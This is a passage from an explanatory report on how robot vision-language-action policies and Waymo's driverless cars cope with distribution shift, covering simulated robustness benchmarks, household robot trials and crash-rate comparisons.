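| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 89.7% |
| Layout of objects | 70.4% | 77.1% | 85.7% |

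Fei and colleagues summarize their results as a drop in success rate from 95% to below 30% after modest changes. That describes π0 well, but OpenVLA-OFT kept more than half of its original success rate after the camera changes.

A new starting pose is probably so damaging because it has the same effect as a slip. From the first step, the arm is in a position the demonstrations did not cover, and the policy has few examples of how to get back. New lighting or a new tabletop changes the image but not the required movements.

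A second camera on the robot's wrist offers some protection, because its view does not change when someone moves the fixed one. OpenVLA-OFT scored 59.7% after the camera changes with its wrist camera and 16.8% without it. Three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs when the fixed camera was blacked out, but almost never when both cameras were.

A policy can also score well without having learned the skill being tested. OpenVLA-OFT performed well with reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues tried giving it no instruction at all. Its success rate barely changed on the group of tasks that involve picking out one object. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell nearly to zero, and in the runs the team examined, the arm still tended to fetch the original object. In training, the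 scene alone had been enough to predict the task, so the policy had learned to rely on the scene instead of the instruction.

A real robot arm showed a similar confusion between objects and movements. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, fine-tuned π0.5 on pairs of skills and objects, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back five centimeters. Then they swapped the pairs. When asked to rotate the banana, the robot usually went to the banana but moved it back. Each run earned one point for the right object, one for the right movement and one for finishing the task. π0.5 earned 95.8% of the points on the training pairs and 38.2% on the swapped ones, little more than it would have earned just for choosing the right object.

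The team's own model, w²VLA, scored 91.7% on the swapped pairs. It processes the object's location separately from the skill, which makes it harder for training to tie one to the other. But w²VLA represents location as a position in the camera image. On LIBERO, where the team supplied the objects' true outlines, its success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8% after the changes to the camera.

### How far newer models have closed the gap

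On LIBERO-Plus as a whole, π0 fell from 94.2% to 53.6%, a loss of about 41 points. π0.5 lost only about 11 points, falling from 96.9% to 85.7%, according to *ΔWAM*. Tsagkas and colleagues report a similar overall score for π0.5, 84.6%.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, trained a model called ABot-M0 on ordinary LIBERO tasks, where it succeeded in 96.8% of runs. Without further training, it succeeded in 80.0% of runs on 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants, a loss of nearly 17 points. Its success rate was again lowest when the starting pose changed, at 60.8%, followed by changes to the camera view, at 65.7%.

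The highest total in these comparisons is doubtful. *ΔWAM* reports 87.8% for its own model, but weighting the model's category scores by the number of variants that Ma and colleagues count in each category gives about 82.8%. The same calculation for π0.5 gives 85.6%, which matches its reported total.

A small gap on LIBERO-Plus also does not mean a model is robust in general. *ΔWAM* includes results on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which makes the same seven kinds of change to simulated tasks for two-armed robots. There, π0.5's success rate fell from 78.4% to 58.6%, and was only 27.6% after changes to the starting pose.

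Simulated changes may also be milder than real ones. New lighting did not lower π0.5's score on the simulated benchmark LIBERO-Plus. But when π0.5 controlled a real two-armed robot moving cooking ingredients, its average progress score fell from 0.73 under normal light to 0.53 under red light and 0.10 under green. These numbers are very uncertain because each condition had only three trials, and colored light is an unusually strong change. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a simulated score will hold in a laboratory, let alone in someone's home.

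### When commands stop having their usual effect

A classifier only has to give an answer, but a policy also depends on equipment to carry its answer out. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes only the robot's equipment and leaves every LIBERO task the same. It simulates 11 kinds of fault, including a twisted camera mount, worn gripper pads and a control loop running at the wrong speed, each at five strengths.

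In the paper's results, six of the nine models succeeded in 95% to 98% of ordinary runs and the other three in 84% to 92%, although its conclusion gives 93% to 98% for all nine. Eight of the models took the full set of tests. Their average success rate fell from 93.2% with no fault to 91.4% at the mildest strength, 76.7% at the middle one and 50.9% at the strongest. The strongest faults are severe, such as a camera moved through 50 degrees of arc or an arm that moves 50% too far.

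Moving the fixed camera reduced performance the most, as in LIBERO-Plus. At the middle strength, it cut the average to 44.8%. But some faults don't change the camera image until the arm moves, such as a calibration error that rotates the direction of every command. With an error of 10 degrees, a 30-centimeter movement ends about five centimeters off target unless the policy corrects it along the way.

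The form of the commands may matter here. Many policies command small movements relative to the arm's current position, such as one centimeter forward, so errors can accumulate. X-VLA instead specifies the pose that the robot's hand should reach, so each new command can correct any error left from the last one. Averaged over all five strengths of this fault, X-VLA succeeded in 96.8% of runs, compared with 97.6% without the fault. The other seven fully tested models scored between 46.0% and 78.1% with the fault. This fits the account of compounding errors, but X-VLA also differs from the other models in ways besides its commands. It was one of the weakest models when the camera moved, with a success rate of 29.5%.

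Training on altered pictures did not help with such hidden faults. A version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on the LIBERO-Plus changes scored 78.7% when the camera moved, compared with 59.0% for the ordinary version. The two versions scored within two points of each other on every fault that did not involve the fixed camera.

The policies relied on their cameras even to locate the arm. Cui and colleagues added noise to the hand position that the robot's sensors reported to the policy, and success did not change. Adding two centimeters of noise to the estimate that the motor controller used made the arm itself move wrongly, and OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks fell from 96% to 47%.

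### Changes in the middle of a task

In the tests so far, the change was in place before the robot started. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, from October 2026, used 17 policies and eight LIBERO tasks to compare 22 static shifts of this kind with 20 runtime shifts, which happen while the robot is working. Reviewers checked that a robot could still complete each altered task.

Runtime shifts lowered success by an average of 26.5 points. LingBot-VA had the smallest drop, 16.7 points, and OpenVLA-OFT the largest. Static shifts lowered it more, by about 32 points on average, though the two sets contain different kinds of change. Under one static shift, a constant delay or other lasting change in the timing of the robot's control, 15 of the 17 policies had success rates of 5% or less. A brief delay during the task lowered success far less.

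The next table shows how three of the policies did under some of the runtime shifts. Cosmos Policy predicts future camera images along with its movements.

| Change during the task | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 93.3% | 97.5% |
| Someone restates the instruction | 95.4% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| Something briefly blocks the camera's view | 95.8% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
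| Images or commands arrive late for a moment | 79.6% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| The object slips to a new spot while the arm carries it | 18.3% | 65.3% | 32.5% |
| The target object moves | 5.4% | 50.4% | 21.7% |
| The camera moves | 38.3% | 16.3% | 75.8% |
| An obstacle appears on the arm's route | 16.8% | 21.1% | 9.0% |
| Something occupies the destination | 17.6% | 19.8% | 21.4% |

All three coped well with short interruptions if the original plan still worked afterwards. They did much worse when they needed a new plan, such as a route around an obstacle.

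Live images did not always help the policies. In some tests, the policy briefly kept receiving the last image from before the change instead of live ones. When an obstacle appeared, four of the five policies tested did better with the old image. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 50.0% of runs with the old image and 9.0% with live ones. The unfamiliar picture may have disrupted the policy more than the obstacle did. But when the object slipped to a new spot, live images helped considerably. π0.5 succeeded in 65.3% of runs with them and 19.4% without.

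New images help a policy only if it has learned how to respond to them, so using them more often is not a general solution. Many policies choose several movements at a time and carry them out before using a new image. Across five changes that required a new plan, average success was 21.6% when the policies completed the whole sequence before using a new image, 24.1% when they used one halfway through, and 19.2% when they used one after every eighth of the sequence.

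Pausing the robot for a while after the change helped more, raising average success by between 18.9 and 28.1 points for four of the five policies. With the pause, π0.5 succeeded in at least 89% of runs under each of the 20 runtime shifts, about as often as in undisturbed runs. This is surprising because waiting alone should not help a robot whose target has moved permanently. The pause may have given some of the disturbances time to end, in which case it would help less with lasting changes.

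Pausing lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 15.7 points. When it paused, it scored about 49% under most of the shifts, even those it otherwise handled well, so the pause itself seems to have caused the drop. A second recovery method, replaying movements from an undisturbed run, lowered the average success rate of all five policies by 16.8 to 40.8 points. A third, returning the arm to its pose from before the change, made little difference for four policies and lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 31.6 points.

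### Several changes at once

A real room can have a new table, different objects and a slow network connection all at once, so *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested some combinations of changes. In one, the container's opening and the way the object had to fit into it changed, and so did the object's appearance. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 87.5% of runs when only the opening and fit changed, and in 99.2% when only the appearance changed. With both changes it succeeded in 12.9% of runs, compared with the about 87% expected if the two had caused failures independently.

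The other four policies did no better on this combination. Across this and two other combinations, success ranged from 9.2% to 12.9%, even though each change alone left success at 69.6% or higher.

These results need some caution because all three combinations include the changed opening, and other combinations lowered success much less. With a new object appearance, a new table surface and a lighting change during the task, success stayed between 75.0% and 86.7%. The low scores are also close to one in eight for every policy, and there were eight test tasks, so the policies may have solved one task almost every time and failed the other seven. The scores would be much the same if a combination had accidentally made most of the tasks impossible.

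Fine-tuning on altered tasks can make a policy more robust, but the benefit depends on the kind of change. π0.5 improved most at getting around obstacles. Its extra training used 800 recorded runs covering ten types of change, and 800 ordinary runs to preserve its existing skills. On tasks outside that training, success after changes to the arm's position rose from 78.7% to 91.7%, and success after changes to the target object's position rose from 61.9% to 68.8%.

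When the camera was moved, π0.5 still scored only 20.8% after the extra training, while Cosmos Policy scored 57.1% without it. An obstacle requires a different path through a scene that otherwise looks the same, but a moved camera changes which place on the table each point in the image corresponds to. The policy then has to relearn where to move for almost everything it sees, and a few hundred examples were apparently too few for that.

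## How well do robots work in places they have never been?

An unfamiliar home changes the view, lighting, furniture and objects at once. In simulation, under some combinations of changes, every policy succeeded in only about one run in ten, so real homes should be very hard. Developers rarely measured how hard, because they usually tested robots in or near the rooms where they had collected the training data. Since 2025, several companies have tested robots in homes where they had collected no training data. One company's robots completed 56% of their tasks and another's completed 99%, but the tasks were different.

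### From pictures and words to movements

A vision-language-action model usually begins as a vision-language model, which has already learned from the web to connect pictures with text. Developers then train it to output movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the robotics company Physical Intelligence built from Google's Gemma 3, a model with four billion adjustable numbers. The company added the *action expert*, a smaller network with 860 million adjustable numbers that turns Gemma 3's internal activity into movements.

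The model receives a prompt, the robot's joint positions, and images from up to four cameras, with a few seconds of history. It outputs 50 movements at a time, enough for one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, then switches to a new batch.

Each training example pairs what the robot recorded up to some moment, o, and a prompt, C, with the movements that followed, a. Training adjusts the model's numbers θ to maximize the average of

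log π_θ(a | o, C),

which means making the recorded movements as probable as possible. In practice the action expert learns an approximate version of this called flow matching. It starts from random numbers and shifts them in five small steps toward a plausible movement. This matters when there are several good ways to act. If half the recordings pass a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that predicted the average would drive the arm into the cup, whereas flow matching can produce either path.

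### Why robot data is scarce

Training on web pages helps a model recognize a spoon, but web pages contain no motor commands for picking one up. People put text on the web for their own reasons, but almost nobody records the joint angles of a robot arm washing dishes unless a developer pays for it. Usually a person has to steer the robot by remote control through every example. When Physical Intelligence trained its 2025 model π0.5, the company had about 400 hours of such recordings from the kind of mobile robot it wanted to test.

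Unlike text, which means the same thing on any computer, robot data is also tied to the hardware that recorded it. Each recording pairs commands for particular joints with images from particular cameras. The same commands would move a longer arm to a different position.

One way around the shortage is to record people instead. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the start-up Sunday used sensor gloves to collect about 10 million household routines in more than 500 homes. Generalist, another robotics company, has over half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wear while they work. Such recordings are much cheaper to make, but a model still has to learn how a human hand's movements correspond to a gripper's.

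Developers can also generate data in simulation. *RoboCasa* (2024), a simulator with 120 kitchens and 100 test tasks, came with more than 100,000 example runs. Policies improved with more generated data, which also showed promise for real tasks. Its successor, *RoboCasa365* (2026), has 365 tasks in 2,500 kitchens, with over 600 hours of human demonstrations and 1,600 hours of generated ones. About 65 of the tasks need a single skill, such as opening a drawer, and the rest combine several, according to Hugging Face's *RoboCasa365* documentation. The kitchen and the task vary, but the standard robot is always the same arm on a wheeled base, so the benchmark measures transfer to new rooms and tasks better than transfer to new robots.

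Simulators never match reality exactly, so a policy trained in one faces a distribution shift on a real robot. A common remedy is *domain randomization*. Developers cannot measure the friction of every real table, so they train the policy on many simulated values, and they also vary lighting, textures, weights and camera positions. A real kitchen then looks like one more variation. The method relies on reality falling within the range the developers chose and on the simulator including the relevant effect. For example, varying the friction of a shirt will not help much if simulated cloth never wrinkles.

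Simulation can be useful for comparing policies even when its success rates differ from those on real robots. NVIDIA found that policy rankings on its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, correlated strongly with rankings on RoboArena, which tests the policies on real robots.

### About a hundred homes

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) examines how many homes a robot needs training data from before it works well in a new one. The team trained versions of the model on mobile-robot data from increasing numbers of homes, then had them clean homes that were not in the data. To see how well the model could do in familiar homes, they trained another version that also had data from the test homes.

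Performance in the new homes rose steadily with the number of training homes. With the full set, it nearly matched that of the version trained in the test homes. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) put the full set at around 104 homes.

In this comparison, only the familiarity of the home changed. π0.5 still often made mistakes, both in choosing what to do and in doing it.

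The figure of about a hundred homes also leaves out much of the training data. Physical Intelligence had recordings from robots without wheels in many other homes. When the team left these out, success at putting named objects from unfamiliar categories into a drawer fell from 94% to 31%, so a developer who copied only the hundred homes would probably not get the same result. Leaving out only the web pictures and text lowered success at the drawer task to 74% but barely changed success at ordinary cleaning tasks, which was 82% instead of 83%. Web data seems to help mainly with identifying things that the robot recordings lack.

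### What richer prompts add

π0.5 received a short description of its task and worked out the next step itself. The training prompts for π0.7, from April 2026, could also contain:

- the next step in more detail, such as "open the fridge door";
- *subgoal images*, which show what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later;
- notes on the recording, including its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot was making a mistake;
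- the type of command, which can set either the joints or the position of the hand.

The notes let Physical Intelligence train on poor recordings, including failures. If a policy learned P(a | o), the probability of each movement a given an observation o, from all the recordings, it would reproduce the mistakes along with the successes. With notes m, it learns P(a | o, m) instead. When the robot is performing a task, the prompt specifies a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

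Ai and colleagues tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They trained versions of the model on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the recordings. As they added worse recordings, the model kept improving if it had the notes but could get worse without them. They also found that removing the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%.

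A separate image generator produces new subgoal images at least every four seconds while the robot works. Because this generator was trained on web images and videos as well as robot recordings, it can depict results that no robot in the dataset has produced. The policy then only has to choose actions that make the scene match the image.

The team tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying objects, using furniture and wiping up spills. π0.7 followed a much larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or the intermediate model π0.6. Counting individual instructions gives higher scores than counting completed jobs, because errors add up over a sequence.

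Two other tests required robots to do the opposite of what the training data showed. In the data, robots always put trash in the trash bin and dirty dishes in a separate bin, and in one test they were instructed to swap the two. The other test was to move food from a microwave to a fridge, when the data only showed the reverse. The older models tended to repeat the familiar routine, much as OpenVLA-OFT kept fetching the original object in simulation. π0.7 did far better on both tests, although it relied heavily on the subgoal images for the microwave task. Both tests are concept shifts, but the instructions stated the change.

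### An old skill on a new body

Researchers call the body that a policy controls its *embodiment*. Most of Physical Intelligence's folding data came from a pair of light arms at one edge of a table. The team tested π0.7 on a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer, much heavier and mounted at the sides of the table. Nobody had recorded any laundry folding on them.

The robot folded T-shirts successfully in 80% of trials. In the original demonstrations, people often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

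Ten experienced operators then steered the same arms by remote control, with three attempts each and no practice, and succeeded 80.6% of the time. With about 30 attempts, that figure has a standard error of roughly seven points, so the true success rates may not be as close as this near tie suggests. When partly finished folds earned credit, the operators averaged 90.9% and π0.7 averaged 85.6%.

The operators had never folded a shirt with the two UR5e arms, though they may have used the arms before. π0.7's training data also included other tasks on those arms, so only the combination of task and robot was new to both. The result is therefore little evidence of how the model would perform on a robot missing from its training data altogether. It also compares the model with people working by remote control, who would fold a shirt far more easily by hand.

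### Coaching through longer tasks

π0.7 could do some short tasks that nobody had deliberately recorded, such as pressing the plunger of a French press or wiping a pair of headphones. Longer ones were a different matter. Asking it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not have worked, according to Ai and colleagues, because the job has several stages and can take up to five minutes.

A person could coach the robot through loading an air fryer, emptying one and toasting a bagel, with instructions like "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The team then used transcripts of the coaching to train a second model to give the instructions. With that model instructing it, the robot did about as well as it had with a live coach, and nobody had to steer its arms to record new movements.

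This suggests that π0.7 could often make the necessary movements but lacked a plan. A general-purpose language model might supply the plan, but Anthropic found that a vision-language-action model did worse when language models supervised it than when it worked alone, although the best recent supervisors closed most of the gap. The strongest supervisors did help on tasks that the robot model could not do by itself.

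π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. As with language models, it is hard to tell which tasks were really new, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge this. The dataset is so large that a similar movement may appear under another label, and similar kitchen appliances did appear in videos of people and in other groups' data. That uncertainty may not matter to someone buying a robot, but it makes it hard to know whether the 60% to 80% would hold for tasks unlike any in the data.

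### Reliability in place and reliability elsewhere

Generalist's GEN-1, also from April 2026, reached 99% on each of three tasks: servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The company's previous model averaged 64% on them, and a version with no earlier training averaged 19%. GEN-1 first learned from recordings of people, with no robot data. It then had to learn both the task and how to control the robot's body from about an hour of robot data per task.

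These results show how quickly a broadly trained model can become reliable at a set task, but not how well it would do in an unfamiliar room. In its longest run, GEN-1 packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. A factory would want that consistency, but a household needs a robot that can cope with a different mess every day.

Its successor, GEN-1.5, needs less preparation. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, reported in August that researchers can show the model a task once, in 3 to 12 seconds, using a pair of hand-held grippers. The robot then attempts the task with the objects in new positions, without further training. In another demonstration, the robot had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, it swept with that instead. Given a dustpan, it pushed the blocks on with its other hand and tipped them into the bowl. Generalist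 compares the short demonstration to reminding the model of something it can almost do already, so this is near transfer more than instruction in a new skill.

Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) tested how reliably its robot, Memo, could fold laundry in rooms that had supplied no training data, with no adjustment for each home. Memo succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%). The garments, lighting and starting piles varied, and the robot worked from either side or the foot of the bed. The success rate was lowest for blouses, at 18 out of 19. Folding a typical garment took a little over two minutes.

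The task itself was narrow. Sunday left out socks, underwear and bras because people usually sort or hang them instead of folding them. Its standard for a good fold was also fairly relaxed, since a fold could have edges up to two inches out of line without losing a point.

A second experiment helps explain the high score. Sunday trained versions of ACT-2 on different amounts of its household recordings, then gave each the same further training on its own robots. It tested them 50 times in the settings used for that further training and 50 times with new settings and garments.

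| Share of household recordings used | Success in familiar settings | Success in new settings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

In familiar settings, the version with no household recordings scored only four points below the best one, so a developer who tested only there would have missed the 86-point gap in new places. The perfect scores may partly reflect luck, because a robot with a true success rate of 94% would still have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding 50 times in a row. That uncertainty hardly affects the contrast between 14% and 90%.

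The choice of recordings mattered as well as the amount. In a separate set of tests, a version trained on an eighth of the recordings, picked for quality, succeeded 75.6% of the time, compared with 64.1% for a version trained on a random half.

The humanoid robot maker Figure found a similar effect over a wider range of housework. Its Helix 2.5 model tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. It completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's recordings of human behavior, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026).

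The tests are easiest to compare by what each one changed.

| Test | What was new | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, 2025 | The home | The robot and the cleaning tasks | Close to a version trained in the test homes |
| π0.7, shirt folding, April 2026 | The pairing of task and robot | A single T-shirt, laid flat on a table | 80% |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | Little, after an hour of robot data per task | The task and the robot | 99% |
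| ACT-2, July 2026 | The room, the garments and how they lay | The robot and the one task | 99.1% |
| Helix 2.5, September 2026 | The home | Three kinds of housework | 56% |

The last column is not a ranking because the tasks differed. To succeed, ACT-2 had to finish one garment, while Helix 2.5 had to finish an entire bed or living room. A single failure rate for housework also depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its figure from Stanford's AI Index. A robot with that failure rate could still fold shirts almost perfectly.

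### Which tasks have left the laboratory

Rivière and Denain reviewed 14 tasks in February 2026 and placed each at one of five stages.

| Stage in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in warehouses; inspecting things underwater |
| In limited real-world trials | Delivering food; carrying people through large buildings |
| Shown to work in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
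| Seriously limited even in the lab | Cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash; watering plants; connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects |
| Only fragments shown | Cooking simple meals; assembling furniture |

The tasks near the top either take place in surroundings people have arranged for the robot or leave room for error. In warehouses, a company can control the layout and keep people away from the machine. Amazon's Vulcan arm works behind a barrier and calls for help with the rare item it cannot handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes with over 99% reliability, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot first.

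Robots can tolerate larger errors when moving around than when handling objects. A robot can cross a room ten centimeters off course without consequences, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for. Navigation also doesn't require the robot to manage contact forces, which is one reason that skills learned in simulation transfer more reliably for navigation than for handling objects.

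Most businesses that want a robot to do harder tasks still train it for their own site. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) announced a service that lets customers upload their own recordings and fine-tune the company's latest models on them. Broad training reduces the data each customer needs, but the service would have little purpose if the models already worked everywhere.

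Laundry has seen the most progress since the review. In February, the best evidence from regular use came from DYNA Robotics, whose robot had folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. Towels are much more uniform than a family's clothes. In the fall, Sunday put its Memo robot into 20 homes chosen from a waiting list. 周 (2026) reported on December 4, in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, that Memo folded 121 loads over several weeks, a total of 1,860 garments. It needed no remote takeover for 99.8% of its working time, and the hardware never broke down.

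If Memo worked at its average pace from July, the folding took about 72 hours, and people controlled it for only about nine minutes of that time. The share of time under human control is not a success rate, because a robot can spend two minutes producing a bad fold without anyone taking over. By Epoch's definitions, the trial makes laundry a pilot deployment but not yet an established product.

**Tidying** has advanced less. When the review came out, Figure had shown a robot tidying only in what looked like a controlled room, so the results from the 30 homes are progress. But a robot that leaves nearly half its jobs unfinished still needs someone to check on it.

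*MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarizes a reporter's experience with Tau Robotics, which charges $60 for a weekly cleaning visit by two robots. Human pilots steer the robots remotely, and the company uses the recordings to train future models. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the front stairs and stalled repeatedly, which Tau blamed on overheating in the pilot's equipment. The second visit went better, though the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

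The pilots already understood what a kitchen was and what needed cleaning, so better transfer would not have fixed those failures. Even a perfect policy would have to use the same claws and climb the same stairs. Tau says its robots can already vacuum and mop without a pilot. Experts expect wider use of humanoid robots in homes to take years, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

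Robots have done many parts of kitchen work, but not the whole job. In late 2025, Sunday's earlier model, ACT-1, cleared dining tables and loaded dishwashers in rental homes it had not trained in. Rivière and Denain point out that a new kitchen may be an easier test than a familiar one in a new state, such as with dried food on the plates or a nearly full dishwasher.

In February, neither robot in the review had lifted a trash bag out of an indoor bin. By April, π0.7 could remove a full bag, fit a new one and put the bin back under the sink. π0.7 had trained on this task, and the test did not include tying the bag or carrying it outside.

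Reliability at **precise work** with small parts does not show that a robot can transfer the skill to new objects. GEN-1 can put a phone in its case 99% of the time, but the review's standard for inserting small objects requires new examples of each kind, such as a key and lock the robot has never handled.

In **cooking**, robots still have only a collection of separate skills. π0.7 can make a peanut butter sandwich, peel vegetables and slice a zucchini, all tasks in its training data, and with coaching it can toast a bagel. To meet Epoch's standard, a robot would have to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and then learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Coaching in words is a step toward that kind of learning. But delays matter more in cooking than in laundry. Memo can pick up a dropped shirt and start again, whereas a robot that fumbles with a pan for two minutes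 may burn the food.

**Furniture assembly** is at least as far off. In the closest demonstration in the review, a robot at Berkeley held the planks of a simple IKEA shelf in place while a person drove in all the screws. The robot could work with only one type of plank, and the last plank needed special handles. The later tests of π0.7 and GEN-1 included folding flat cardboard into boxes, which takes precision and two hands, but a box has no screws or loose parts and its folds are already marked.

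## How do driverless cars cope with new cities, bad weather and rare events?

Driverless taxis are the largest public deployment of a learned machine skill. The best-documented service is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo operated in 15 US cities in November 2026. A household robot can usually stop safely when it can't interpret a room, but a car that stops in traffic can cause a crash.

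Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. They do all the driving without human supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as approved streets and weather. Engineers call these conditions the *operational design domain*. No car has yet reached Level 5, which requires driving under all conditions, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund.

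### Keeping the road familiar

Most of the methods described so far try to make a model cope with distribution shift. Driverless-car companies also try to avoid conditions that differ from those in training. They choose which streets their cars use, and they can withdraw cars from an area when a storm is coming. Since April 2026, California's emergency officials have been able to order a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

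Detailed maps record lanes, curbs and traffic signals in advance, so the car mainly has to detect whatever is moving or has changed. The cars also carry several kinds of sensors, which fail under different conditions. Cameras detect signs and colors but work poorly in glare and darkness. Lidar measures distances with laser light, which heavy rain or snow can scatter. Radar works in most weather but produces a less detailed picture.

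Simulation lets developers test driving software on events that are too rare or dangerous to wait for. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated runs. The software received perfect information about traffic lights and nearby objects, so it could not fail by misperceiving them. It still crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as an average human driver.

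Waymo did much better in its own simulation, which reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. But every crash began with a human mistake, so the test could not reveal mistakes that only a machine would make.

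A car can contact remote staff when its software cannot interpret a scene. The staff give it information while it continues to do the driving. This works only if the software detects that something is wrong, so a car that fails to recognize a road closure will not request help with it.

### Entering a new city

The driving software carries over to a new city, but the map, local testing and permits are new. Waymo starts with closed-course trials, then tests on public roads in phases. In California, companies must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to offer a service. The minimum for ordinary cars is 50,000 miles in each phase (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). That is far too few miles to measure safety. At the human rate Waymo uses for comparison, an average driver would have about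 0.2 injury crashes in 50,000 miles, so even a poor system could easily have none.

Launches have become much faster. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020. San Francisco followed two years later, Los Angeles a year after that, and Austin, on a small scale, in 2024. It served five cities in November 2025, according to CBS News, and 15 a year later. (Counts differ slightly: Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, gives 13 operating areas.)

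Each launch still takes months or years. In California, the Public Utilities Commission is one of two state agencies that must approve a paid service. It took from January 28 to August 14, 2026 to approve one Waymo request, which the company supplemented in May (CPUC, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Waymo was testing in Philadelphia in July 2026 but had no driverless service there. In Tokyo, where cars drive on the left, the company began in April 2025 by collecting data with human drivers, according to a Reuters report cited in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026).

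### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company's analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer. The calculation is simple:

1 − (0.67 Waymo crashes per million miles) / (3.77 human crashes per million miles) = 0.82.

Making the two rates comparable is difficult. Waymo counts every crash that injured anyone, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. It calculates the human rate from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. It then makes two adjustments.

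The first figure allows for injury crashes that people never report to the police, about 32% of the total by a federal estimate. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed, a comparison that doesn't require the correction.

The second adjustment is for location, because dense districts have more crashes. If Waymo drives 30% of its miles downtown and human drivers drive 5% of theirs there, the human downtown figures get a weight of six. Developers use the same reweighting for covariate shift.

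| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Austin and Atlanta are the two newest cities in the table. Waymo's crash rate in Atlanta is within the range of the three older cities, and its rate in Austin is slightly below that range. This is good evidence that the skill carries over to a new city, at least once the company has judged its cars ready to drive there. The percentages vary more than Waymo's crash rates do, mainly because the human benchmarks differ so much.

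All 271.3 million miles were driven in these five cities, so the analysis does not cover the cities Waymo has added since. It also leaves out freeways, includes little or no driving in snow, and does not adjust for the time of day. It does not report deaths separately. At their 2021 to 2024 rate, human drivers on similar roads would be expected to have about six fatal crashes over this distance, which is too few for a precise comparison.

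### What an independent check found

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for IIHS. Until June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, whereas people often don't report a dented bumper to anyone. The researchers therefore read the description of each driverless crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. In 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo had 64 crashes that met this test, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

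The check is not completely independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the companies write the crash descriptions. No other operator publishes enough mileage for this kind of comparison, so the results are weak evidence about driverless cars in general.

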